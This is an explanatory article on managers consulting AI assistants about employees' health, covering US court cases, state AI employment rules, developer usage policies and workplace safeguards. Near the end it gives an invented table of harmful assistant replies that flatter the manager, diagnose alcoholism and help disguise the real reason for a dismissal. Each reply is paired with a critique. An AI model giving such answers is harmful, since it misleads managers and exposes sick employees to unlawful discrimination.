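European employees have more protection. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's private messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him in advance that it might read his messages.

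AI companies' rules treat an employee who uses the chatbot himself differently from one whose manager discusses him with it. An employee who uses it himself is a user, so a chatbot built on Claude should not withhold information in ways that damage his interests, or prevent him from getting help he urgently needs. He still has less authority than his employer. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) noted that users may not know about the developer's instructions, which have greater authority than their own. If an employee asks whether his manager will see the conversation, the answer he gets therefore depends on what the employer has told the chatbot.

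Confiding in the chatbot can also help the employee. If he writes that he is in treatment and needs Monday mornings free, he has arguably asked his employer for an accommodation, because the company told staff to take HR questions to that tool. American employees don't need special words to make such a request. The law seems unsettled on whether a message to a chatbot counts, so he would be wise to ask a person as well.

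A single HR agent may serve both an employee and his manager. The employee could ask it on Sunday night whether the company's insurance covers alcohol treatment, and his manager could ask it on Monday morning why he keeps coming in late. A lawyer could not normally advise both of them. The agent can do so safely only if the employer has set it up so that nothing from the employee's conversation reaches the manager's, not even a vague hint that he "may be dealing with something personal".

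## What has happened in real disputes, and who answers for a harmful decision?

There seems to be no reported court case in which a manager asked a chatbot about an employee's illness or addiction and the employee then sued. The closest disputes concern software that workers say their employers used to process accommodation requests, rank employees for layoff or screen job applicants. In most of these disputes, no court has decided whether the workers' allegations are true.

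### Amazon and the doctors' notes

Amazon told its office staff to come in five days a week and made it harder for disabled employees to get permission to work from home. Soper and Day (2025) report in *Amazon's return-to-office mandate sparks disability complaints* that at least two employees complained to the EEOC and to the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise. They said, among other things, that Amazon had partly automated its handling of accommodation requests and so did not fully understand what a disabled person could do or what might help.

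The reporters saw screenshots from an in-house coding tool. These appeared to include prompts, or written instructions, for AI software that would evaluate forms from employees and their doctors. The prompts explained that an injury can affect one arm or both, suggested follow-up questions, and listed many possible accommodations for people with low vision. The screenshots suggest that someone at Amazon was building or running such a system, but they don't show how many requests it handled or whether it changed the outcome of any.

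Amazon replied that the process was empathetic and that the interactions weren't automated. But a person could hold every conversation with an employee and still rely on a software summary that left out the most important line of the doctor's note.

One worker repeatedly reposted a survey about the policy after Amazon deleted it, and more than 200 colleagues answered. Over 71% of the disabled respondents said the company had denied or failed to meet most of their requests. Angry employees were probably the most likely to reply, and the figure isn't evidence about AI. One respondent, whose chronic pain limited driving to 15 minutes at a time, said Amazon had recommended pulling over to stretch, although the commute was on a busy freeway. Amazon didn't dispute the accounts. The advice to stretch could have come from software matching a symptom to a list or from a hurried person.

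Under American law, an employer is expected to discuss an accommodation with the employee who asks for it. David Hutt, legal director of the National Disability Rights Network, told Soper and Day that a "rote" AI process would not count as such a discussion. Chai Feldblum, a former EEOC commissioner, thought companies would inevitably use AI for these requests, but said she would not leave the final judgement to it. No agency seems to have published a finding on the AI part of the complaints.

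In one anecdote from the Disability Management Employer Council, an American association for people who run leave programmes, a software tool denied an employee's request to extend a leave past 12 weeks. The FMLA, the federal law on medical leave, provides 12 weeks, so software that applied only that rule would refuse any extension. But the ADA may still require the employer to allow more time as a reasonable accommodation. A single anecdote can't show how often this mistake happens.

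The EEOC takes a generous view of how much extra leave the ADA requires, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled in *Severson v. Heartland Woodcraft* (2017) that the ADA does not entitle an employee to months of further leave. Even that court accepted that a few extra days or weeks might be reasonable. An employee who needed 13 weeks to finish a treatment programme would therefore have an arguable case almost anywhere in the country, and a tool with a fixed limit would never take this into account.

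### Meta and the layoff list

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees selected for layoff sued the company anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July. Carrier Management (2026) described the case as apparently the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored and ranked staff with a collection of internal AI tools (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). According to the article, all 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received a disability accommodation. About half had taken leave for pregnancy, a new child or another relative. The alleged tools included an assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents,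 dashboards that counted how much each person used AI, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, email and browser history. The tools allegedly kept measuring people who were on leave, so their scores fell while they were away.

Some of the most damaging allegations against Meta concern what managers said and wrote. Tilo (2026), in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, reports that one manager allegedly told an employee that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to termination, offered a favourable performance letter if the employee gave up the leave, and refused to put the threat in writing in order to "avoid a paper trail". Another manager allegedly blamed a lowered rating on the "broken time" when an injury had kept the employee from working. If true, these accounts would be strong evidence against Meta even if no AI tool was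 involved.

Meta says that people made the decisions. In a sworn statement, Linh Doan, one of its HR directors, listed the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan said that AI did not select anyone, and that Meta did not choose any of the 26 because of leave, disability or any other protected characteristic (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*).

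A person can choose whom to dismiss and still rely on a number that software produced. Doan's list includes past performance ratings, which the employees say depended partly on how much they had used AI tools. If so, an absence could have lowered an employee's rating months before anyone used it to pick names. Meta denies that it used AI usage to conduct performance reviews, and examining the reviews could settle the dispute.

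#### What the judge decided

The employees asked for an emergency order to keep their jobs while they pursued their claims in private arbitration. Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July. He found that they had raised "serious questions" but had not shown they were likely to win, because the two sides' sworn accounts conflicted and nobody had yet tested Meta's account.

An emergency order also requires harm that money can't repair later. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, Orrick held that an arbitrator could make up for lost health insurance, leave and shares with damages or back pay. This rule is hard on people who are ill, because an employee who loses insurance halfway through treatment may win the money back two years later, after the treatment has stopped. Orrick was more sympathetic to four employees with work visas, who would have up to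 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four.

At the next hearing, on 24 August, Orrick said that the employees were unlikely to win a longer-lasting injunction and that the record did not persuade him their claims would succeed (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He thought the claims probably belonged in arbitration, where the employees could still ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. No later written ruling seems to have been reported. No court has decided whether Meta used AI to choose people for dismissal.

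### How a neutral score can count leave against someone

The employees' central claim rests on the fact that someone who takes 12 weeks off will produce less in a year than a colleague who works straight through, as the law firm Holland & Hart notes in its commentary *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*. One of the employees says the system treated her leave as a gap in her use of AI instead of excluding it from the period measured.

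Suppose a company counts how many pieces of work each of three employees finishes. Employee B is the fastest but takes three months of medical leave.

| Employee | Months worked | Output per month worked | Total for the year | Total ÷ 12 | Total ÷ months worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 108 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 9.5 | 114 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the company divides everyone's total by 12, it counts B's leave as three months of no output, and B comes last. If it divides by the months each person worked, B comes first and C comes last. A manager who saw only the uncorrected scores could dismiss B in good faith, without knowing that B had been on leave.

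Correcting for whole months isn't always enough, because employees can take medical leave in single mornings. Suppose the man in the running example finishes one piece of work a day and spends four Monday mornings at a clinic in a month with 20 working days. He works the equivalent of 18 days and finishes 18 pieces. A system that removes only whole months of leave would record a 10% fall in his output, though he worked as fast as ever. The company would have to divide his output by 18 days to score him correctly. Even this wouldn't help someone whose illness slowed their work in the weeks before the leave began.

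Under the FMLA's regulations, an employer may not treat protected leave as a negative factor when it decides whom to promote, discipline or dismiss. But if an employee misses a sales target because of leave, the employer may withhold the bonus for reaching it, provided it treats people on comparable kinds of leave the same way. An HR agent that applied the bonus rule when choosing whom to lay off would make a serious legal mistake.

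### The employer and the manager

The employer is the most likely to pay for a harmful decision because it dismisses the employee, whatever software its managers consult. Under the ADA, an employee who wins can get back pay and sometimes reinstatement. Punitive damages and compensation for distress are together capped at $50,000 for the smallest employers the law covers and $300,000 for those with more than 500 employees.

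An employer may be liable even if the person who signed the dismissal had no prejudice. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's military service made accusations against him, and an HR executive relied on those accusations when she dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor acts to get someone dismissed and that action is a proximate cause of the dismissal. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to disability cases.

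An AI summary could easily pass a manager's bias on to someone else in this way. If an assistant turned the manager's message about the late Mondays into a tidy paragraph in a case file, an HR officer might approve the dismissal without seeing the words "he must be an alcoholic". The company could not safely rely on the officer's ignorance as a defence.

Managers face less personal risk under the ADA than under the FMLA, since most federal courts don't allow employees to sue supervisors individually under the ADA. The FMLA defines "employer" to include people who act in the employer's interest towards an employee, so courts have let employees of private companies sue individual managers. A manager who used an AI assistant to force an employee out of her job before her treatment leave began could therefore be sued along with the company.

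### The software vendor

The main case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

Workday argued that anti-discrimination law didn't cover it because it wasn't the applicants' employer. The court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because it was plausible that employers had given its software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing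 others.

In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead on behalf of a larger group, so Mobley can notify other applicants and invite them to join. This was a preliminary step, and Workday can challenge the grouping later.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin made two further rulings that matter for health. One let the applicants pursue claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed these claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its Californian headquarters. Under that law an agent is liable for its own conduct, so the applicants don't have to show that any particular employer broke the law.

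Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that did not involve AI. A company that screened new recruits for employers had asked them intrusive questions about their health, including cancer, mental illness and HIV. Kristina Raines lost a job offer after she declined to say when her last period had been. The court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable when it carries out regulated activities for an employer. A vendor whose HR agent asked Californian employees improper health questions would be in a fairly similar position.

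The other ruling concerned Jill Hughes, one of the applicants who joined Mobley. She alleges that hiring tools can detect signs of illness, such as "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and reject people because of them. Lin let Hughes add these allegations to her disability claim but did not decide whether Workday's software does this.

In early July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on whether job applicants can bring this type of age claim. That is the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. After more than three years, no court has found Workday liable.

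The agency argument would be harder to use against a vendor whose software only gives advice. An employer that lets an HR agent reject accommodation requests has delegated one of its own functions, but it delegates much less when a manager asks an AI coach for advice and then makes the decision himself. If the manager used a personal ChatGPT account, the employer has delegated nothing to OpenAI.

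### The model developer

No court seems to have held a developer liable for a decision that an employer made using the developer's model. A case from another field raises the related question of whether a developer owes anything to someone who never used its product. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. A woman had settled a disability benefits claim against the insurer and later regretted it. According to the insurer, she asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice, dismissed the lawyer, and used ChatGPT to write dozens of court filings to try to reopen the case.

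Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and abusing the legal process. It wants about $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

Like the insurer, an employee dismissed after a manager took a chatbot's advice would have been harmed by a conversation he had no part in. But he would have trouble showing that the chatbot caused the dismissal. The manager chose what to tell it, could have ignored the reply, and needed the company's authority to fire anyone. OpenAI could also point to its usage policies, which forbid customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review. The employee would have an easier claim against the company, which carried out the dismissal and owes him duties under employment law.

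### Proof and arbitration

The Meta employees' biggest problem was that, in Orrick's words, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". They knew their leave dates and ratings, but not how Meta had picked a list of 8,000 people from a workforce of about 80,000. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* that Orrick said he had to take Meta at its word because the employees had no evidence to rebut it. The employees' lawyers publicly asked current and former staff to come forward with information.

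Arbitration adds to the difficulty. Like a majority of American workers, the Meta employees had signed agreements to take disputes to a private arbitrator, which prevented them from joining a class action or going before a jury. They got into court only through a narrow exception for temporary orders, which companies usually use to protect trade secrets. Mobley didn't have this problem because applicants hadn't signed an arbitration agreement with Workday.

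Arbitration is much less suitable for a claim about software than for a simple claim by a single employee, because the evidence from one software case can help everyone the same system scored. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers, told Wiessner that an employee who proved that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Employers say that arbitration is quicker and cheaper, which may be true for a single employee with a simple claim.

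An arbitration agreement doesn't bind the EEOC. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), a restaurant chain dismissed a grill operator soon after he had a seizure at work. He had agreed to arbitrate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could still sue and seek compensation for him. An employee in the same position can therefore file a charge with the EEOC, though it takes up only a small share of the charges it receives.

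### The manager's chat log as evidence

If he sued, the man who came in late on Mondays might have better evidence than the Meta employees, because his manager wrote down a belief about his health and a wish to fire him in the same dated message. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company that expects to be sued must stop deleting them. If the manager used a personal account, the man's lawyer could ask the manager for the conversation. The lawyer would first have to suspect that it existed, so it makes sense to ask early in such a case whether anyone consulted an AI tool.

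The company might argue that the conversation was privileged, as a talk with its lawyer would have been. A February 2026 ruling suggests that this argument would usually fail. In *United States v. Heppner*, a former company chairman facing fraud charges had used Claude to work through his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, held that prosecutors could use the resulting documents because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to others, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

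Rakoff left open the possibility of a different result when a lawyer directs the client to use the tool. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. She was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her employer, and the judge treated the exchanges as preparation for the case, which a separate rule protects. Neither decision binds other courts.

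The manager's message has a weaker claim to protection than either of these because he wrote it before there was any dispute, to decide what to do about an employee. A conversation requested by the company's lawyer, on a company account with confidentiality terms, would be more likely to be protected. An assistant that suggests talking to a lawyer before writing down theories about someone's health is therefore giving good advice, though the same advice could help a company keep embarrassing facts from the employee.

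Companies can already withhold some of what they know about their software in lawsuits. In June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to hand it over. The job applicants suing Workday in *Mobley* therefore cannot see the results of the company's own tests and must try to show in other ways that the tools discriminate.

### State rules on AI in employment

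California, Illinois and Colorado have each passed rules that directly address AI in employment decisions. California's rules took effect on 1 October 2025, and the Meta employees cite them in their complaint. The California rules apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems, which they define as computational processes that make an employment decision or help a human make one. They also treat a company that performs an employer's functions through such a system as the employer's agent. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested the system for bias and what it did about the results.

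The definition is broad enough that it might cover the running example. A tool that scores attendance and recommends discipline plainly helps a human decide. A general chatbot that answers "can I fire him?" arguably does too, in which case a Californian employer would have to keep the conversation for four years. The rules exclude ordinary software such as word processors and spreadsheets, and a company could argue that this exclusion also covers a chatbot that only polishes the wording of a letter.

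From 1 January 2027, separate Californian privacy rules will require larger businesses to notify workers before using technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. The rules probably don't cover a manager who considers a chatbot's advice and then makes the decision himself.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, discipline, discharge and most other employment decisions. It also requires them to tell employees that they use AI for these purposes. The act protects people with disabilities and applies to very small employers, including many that the ADA doesn't cover. A general notice would tell the man that AI might have played a part in his dismissal, but not what his manager had typed.

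Colorado passed a law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Employers will have to give notice when they use automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision will be able to get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. The right to correct data could help an employee whose file contains a manager's guess about his drinking, but only if the guess went into a system the law covers.

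### Discrimination without intent

The Meta employees also rely on "disparate impact", the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others and the job doesn't require it. Their lawyers argue that a score which records leave as poor performance hurts women more than men, because women take more leave for pregnancy and caring. This theory is especially useful against software, since employees don't have to prove that a manager or programmer meant to discriminate. The argument about women falls under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex and religion but not disability.

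The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate impact theory. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate it from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC, which had earlier backed Mobley's case, has since dropped some workers' cases because of the order. Workers can still sue on their own, as Ortutay and Olson note, and several states ban disparate impact discrimination in their own laws.

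Weakening the disparate impact rule under Title VII would not remove the equivalent rule for disability, because the ADA contains its own. The ADA forbids selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" people with disabilities, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *Raytheon v. Hernandez*, the case about the recovered addict, the Supreme Court accepted that employees can bring disparate impact claims under the ADA. Federal agencies may now be less willing to bring these claims for employees, so employees and their lawyers may have to bring more of them themselves.

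The man who came in late on Mondays would not need this theory if his manager fired him for being an alcoholic, because that would be intentional discrimination. The theory would matter more if software put him on a layoff list because his Monday mornings at a clinic had lowered his score.

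## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

An employee who comes in late on Mondays would benefit most from safeguards that work before his manager acts, because he may never learn about the manager's conversation with the assistant. Most of these safeguards also make the assistant less useful to the manager or give HR more work.

### Topic limits and escalation

A topic limit stops an assistant from handling certain questions and makes it refer the user to a person. Perceptyx, which sells employee surveys and coaching software, uses one in its AI coach. According to Perceptyx's *AI Coaching and Sensitive Topics*, the coach offers supportive guidance on legal, ethical or safety issues such as harassment and discrimination, and directs the user to HR or another part of the organisation instead of trying to resolve the issue itself.

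Perceptyx trained the coach on many sensitive scenarios but gives no test results, and its published rules don't mention health or addiction. The coach would probably treat "He must be an alcoholic, can I fire him?" as a legal issue. But "help me coach someone who struggles with Mondays" looks like an ordinary coaching question, so the coach may never mention HR to a manager who describes the problem that way.

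A referral works only if the manager follows it. Perceptyx doesn't share individual conversations with the employer, so HR can't follow up with a manager who ignores the advice. An assistant that offered to book the meeting would make escalation easier, but it would also send more work to employee relations teams, which are already busy.

### Rules about what managers may type

The University of Minnesota sorts HR uses of AI into low, medium and high risk. Staff may use AI to summarise public information about benefits, which is low risk. Sample scripts for difficult conversations are medium risk, so a person must review them and document the review, and prompts "must not include real case details." Deciding whether an employee is eligible for something is high risk, and staff may not use AI for it. The university also forbids using AI to make predictions from HR data, which would rule out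 software that searches personnel records for signs of illness.

Under these rules, the manager could ask for a script for a conversation with someone who is often late. The guess about alcohol would never enter the tool, so the tool could not repeat or store it. But the advice might not account for something important, such as the employee's job driving a truck. A more practical rule would forbid names, medical details and guesses about health, but let the manager describe the conduct, the type of job, and the country or state.

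Managers will find a complete ban hard to follow because they usually ask for help with a real case. Minnesota's own guidance tells staff to put only public data into AI, but it makes an awkward exception for performance documents, which consist of real details about a real person. Staff may use AI to summarise these documents for a review or improvement plan, with names removed "whenever possible".

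An employer could add a filter that warns managers when a message contains a name and a medical term. It would catch "Dave is an alcoholic" but miss "he reeked again on Monday".

### Medical files and chat records

An HR agent typically answers a question by searching company records and passing relevant passages to the language model. The employer can instruct the model not to reveal medical details or keep medical files out of the search. Keeping them out is much safer because the model can't repeat a passage it never received, however the manager words the request. American employers must keep most of this information in separate files anyway.

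Medical details also turn up in ordinary places, such as a calendar entry that reads "clinic" or an old email to a team leader. And strict separation can hurt the employee. If approved treatment explains two of the four late Mondays, an agent that can't see leave records will count all four against him. The leave system could solve this by sending the agent only the number of unexcused late arrivals. A manager who remembers four late arrivals and sees only two counted could work out that the company had approved something, but not why.

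Employers also choose how long to keep the conversations and who may read them. Deleting them quickly limits the damage from a leak like the one at H&M, but it may destroy an employee's only evidence that his manager thought he was an alcoholic. A reasonable compromise is to keep the conversations in an archive that only a few HR and legal staff can open, log each access, and stop the assistant from using them in later chats. These settings don't apply when a manager uses a personal account.

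### Does human review work?

People sometimes copy a biased AI almost exactly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants in the United States four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for a high-status job, about 90% of the time participants chose mostly candidates from the recommended group. When the AI was only moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. The advice often swayed even participants who thought it was poor.

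The participants had some reason to follow the AI's advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so the advice was one of the few things that distinguished them, and nobody would actually get or lose a job.

Professionals were much less likely to follow AI advice in an experiment for the European Commission. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each pair. Participants followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, and would have agreed with it about half the time if they had ignored it. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that discriminated. The discriminatory AI still reduced Italian applicants' chances of being chosen.

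Resisting the AI did not help the HR professionals make better choices when they had to pick applicants who were good at adding numbers. Those who used the discriminatory AI, which its designers had optimised for accuracy, picked people who completed about 60 sums on average. If they had always followed it, the average would have been about 65. In interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers that guidance, along with data on their own decisions and possible biases.

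Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. They divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 would mean equal rates. The ratio was 0.699 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.813 for recruiters working alone, and 0.854 for recruiters who first looked at the AI's list.

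Most of that improvement came from candidates the recruiters found in their own searches after seeing the list (0.876), rather than from those they picked from it (0.791). However, the recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed in other ways. The system also hid candidates' names, photos and gender from the recruiters.

These studies concern hiring, and none tested bias about illness. Still, the Danish result suggests that reviewers should look for evidence independently and not just approve or reject what the AI proposes. SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative* gives similar advice about workplace investigations, based on an interview with Jacqueline Schafer, the founder of Clearbrief, an AI company that SHRM supports. Schafer says AI should not be the first to judge misconduct or credibility, because its suggestion could influence the investigator.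 The article also recommends linking every statement in an AI draft to its source. A claim that the man "has an alcohol problem" would then link only to his manager's message.

Making someone responsible for the result doesn't guarantee a careful review. Lawyers are responsible for checking the filings they sign, but according to SHRM, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had logged more than 1,700 cases of AI errors in court filings by late July 2026, over 160 of them in employment law.

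In the running example, the reviewer should be someone other than the manager, because he made the guess. The reviewer should also have the authority to stop a dismissal.

### Audits and notice to employees

An employer can check whether people who took medical leave receive worse ratings or lose their jobs more often than others. This works best in large companies. Suppose a company dismisses 5% of its staff each year, and 50 employees have taken medical leave. It would expect to dismiss two or three of them. Dismissing five would be double the usual rate, but chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. If it dismissed 50 out of 500, which is the same rate, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

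A small employer can test the assistant by asking it the same question with and without a mention of medical leave and comparing the answers. Guey and colleagues recommend that HR departments evaluate a model's advice before they use it. They point to New York City's Local Law 144, which bans automated tools for hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the results are public. But that law doesn't cover dismissal, and its audits examine sex, race and ethnicity, not disability or leave.

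An audit may fix a tool without helping the person it has already harmed. A specific notice could help that person directly. For example, the employer could tell an employee, before making any decision, that his manager had consulted an AI tool about his lateness and that he could see and correct what the manager had typed. But some managers would avoid the official tool so that they didn't have to tell anyone.

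Job seekers seem to want this kind of control. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which they chose between hypothetical hiring processes. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a person decided after seeing the AI's suggestions than if AI decided alone. A right to appeal and a right to opt out each mattered more to them than a bias audit.

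### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in employment without human review. They also forbid using the service to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes", or to infer emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

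The policies don't define "sensitive attributes", but the term would normally include health. A manager therefore probably breaks the rules by asking ChatGPT to judge from four late Mondays whether a man is an alcoholic, or by asking whether his emails sound depressed. Asking whether the company may dismiss someone for lateness is probably allowed, as long as a person makes the decision. OpenAI sets no qualifications for that person, so it could be the manager who made the guess. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* tells people who use ChatGPT at work that their company's rules come first.

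Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has stricter rules on dismissal. Before a manager uses Claude's recommendation to evaluate, discipline or dismiss a worker, someone with training or experience in the field must review it and have the authority to change it. The worker must also be clearly told that AI produced the recommendation. The policy also forbids discrimination based on disability, the misuse of health data, and emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons. The current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document.

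These employment rules used to be narrower. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* applied them only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses, which may have left out many HR agents.

The current rules still have a large gap. They don't cover general information, internal drafting that stops short of the final recommendation, or carrying out a decision that a person has already made. A manager who asks about the law on lateness therefore doesn't have to tell the employee. Apparently, neither does a manager who has already decided to fire an employee and only wants a letter, although that is when the employee most needs someone to review the decision. The ban on disability discrimination would still apply.

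### Who would notice a breach?

Both developers monitor how people use their models and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But they would struggle to enforce the employment rules this way, because the important steps happen outside the chat. Anthropic can't tell from a conversation whether an HR specialist later reviewed the advice or whether anyone told the employee. A single polite question about lateness also gives a developer little reason to investigate.

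Employers also can't see the advice managers get through personal accounts or from confidential coaches. Confidentiality encourages managers to ask for help honestly, but it means a coach could give fifty managers the same bad advice without HR finding out. The employees affected would have the strongest reason to complain, but they may not know about the advice.

HR could ask every manager who proposes a dismissal whether they consulted an AI tool about the employee, and request a copy of the conversation. This would cost very little. A manager could lie, but the false statement would be on record. Scanning every manager's chats for medical words would catch more cases, but it would expose employees' health information to more people and probably push some managers to use personal accounts.

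### When the assistant refuses

People dislike refusals, sometimes more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 participants a series of AI replies to general questions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare. Refusing some questions didn't make people trust the system's other answers more.

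The way an assistant refuses also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five kinds of reply on 480 people. Replies that gave general information but no actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But these replies were deliberately vague and didn't state that anything had been left out, so a manager who received one might think he had the whole answer. It would be more honest to openly decline to diagnose the employee and then help the manager deal with the employee's lateness.

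Participants liked complete answers best, even when playing a user with harmful motives. An employer therefore shouldn't use managers' satisfaction ratings to decide when the assistant should refuse.

Neither experiment checked whether people tried another chatbot, so the results can't show how many managers would switch. Some probably would, since many managers in Beautiful.ai's survey were open to using AI tools regardless of formal rules. A manager who switched would be using a tool without the employer's instructions, contract or logs. The official tool would then look safer even though the employee was worse off.

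A refusal can also delay action in an emergency. Suppose a manager writes that a forklift driver is swaying and smells of alcohol, and the assistant replies only that it can't discuss employees' health. The driver might keep working until someone in HR answers the phone. Every topic limit therefore needs an exception for immediate danger, even though this adds a sentence or two that most managers won't need.

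### Two answers to the late-Mondays message

Both of the answers below are invented. The harmful one is friendly and confident, so a manager might well prefer it.

| Harmful answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "You've been very patient, and yes, you can probably let him go." | It flatters the manager and answers a legal question without knowing which country's law applies. |
| "Missing Mondays and smelling of alcohol at work are classic signs of alcoholism." | It makes a diagnosis and changes the facts. The man was late, not absent, and the manager didn't say where or when the colleague smelled alcohol. |
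| "Ask him how much he drinks and whether he has ever been in rehab." | An American employer would need much better evidence to ask these questions. |
| "Tell him he has to see a counsellor if he wants to keep his job." | This resembles the order that led to Emily Kroll's lawsuit. |
| "Meanwhile, write down every mistake he has made this year." | It builds a one-sided file, with no room for his explanation and no comparison with his colleagues. |
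| "I can draft the dismissal letter now. We'll only mention lateness, so you'll be covered." | It helps to hide the manager's real reason, and hiding it doesn't make the dismissal lawful. |

A sound answer takes longer to read, but it gives the manager something to do at each step.

| Sound answer | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| "Is he at work now, and does he seem unsteady, confused or ill? If so, keep him away from vehicles and machinery, stay with him, and call emergency services if he seems seriously unwell." | It deals with danger first and doesn't assume that alcohol is the cause. |
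| "From what you've told me, he was late on four of five Mondays, and a colleague reported a smell of alcohol. Ask the colleague when and where that was." | It separates what the manager can check from what he heard, and asks for the missing details. |
| "I can't tell whether he has a drinking problem, and you don't need to know that to deal with the lateness." | It openly refuses to diagnose him but keeps helping. |
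| "Which country or state does he work in, and does he drive or use machinery?" | The law and the safety rules depend on the answers. |
| "Check the attendance log for the whole team, and ask HR whether any of his late starts were approved." | It tests whether the manager is treating him differently, without asking for medical details. |
| "Then talk to him privately. Give him the dates, ask what happened, and ask whether anything would help him arrive on time." | It keeps to conduct and lets him explain. He can ask for a change without having to name an illness. |
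| "If you have an employee assistance programme, tell him how to contact it, as you would with anyone. Don't order him to go." | It offers confidential help without treating him as a patient. |
| "If he mentions a health condition or asks for a later start, don't press him for details. Ask HR to discuss a reasonable accommodation with him." | It passes the request to someone trained to handle it and limits what the manager learns. |
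| "Don't decide on dismissal yet. Take that question to HR or an employment lawyer, along with his explanation. Tell them about your suspicion, and make clear that it is only a suspicion." | A reviewer who doesn't know about the manager's belief can't check whether it is driving the decision. |

The last line is harder to act on in a small firm with no HR department, where the manager may have to pay for a lawyer. A manager in Britain could call Acas, a public body that gives employers and workers free advice on employment law.

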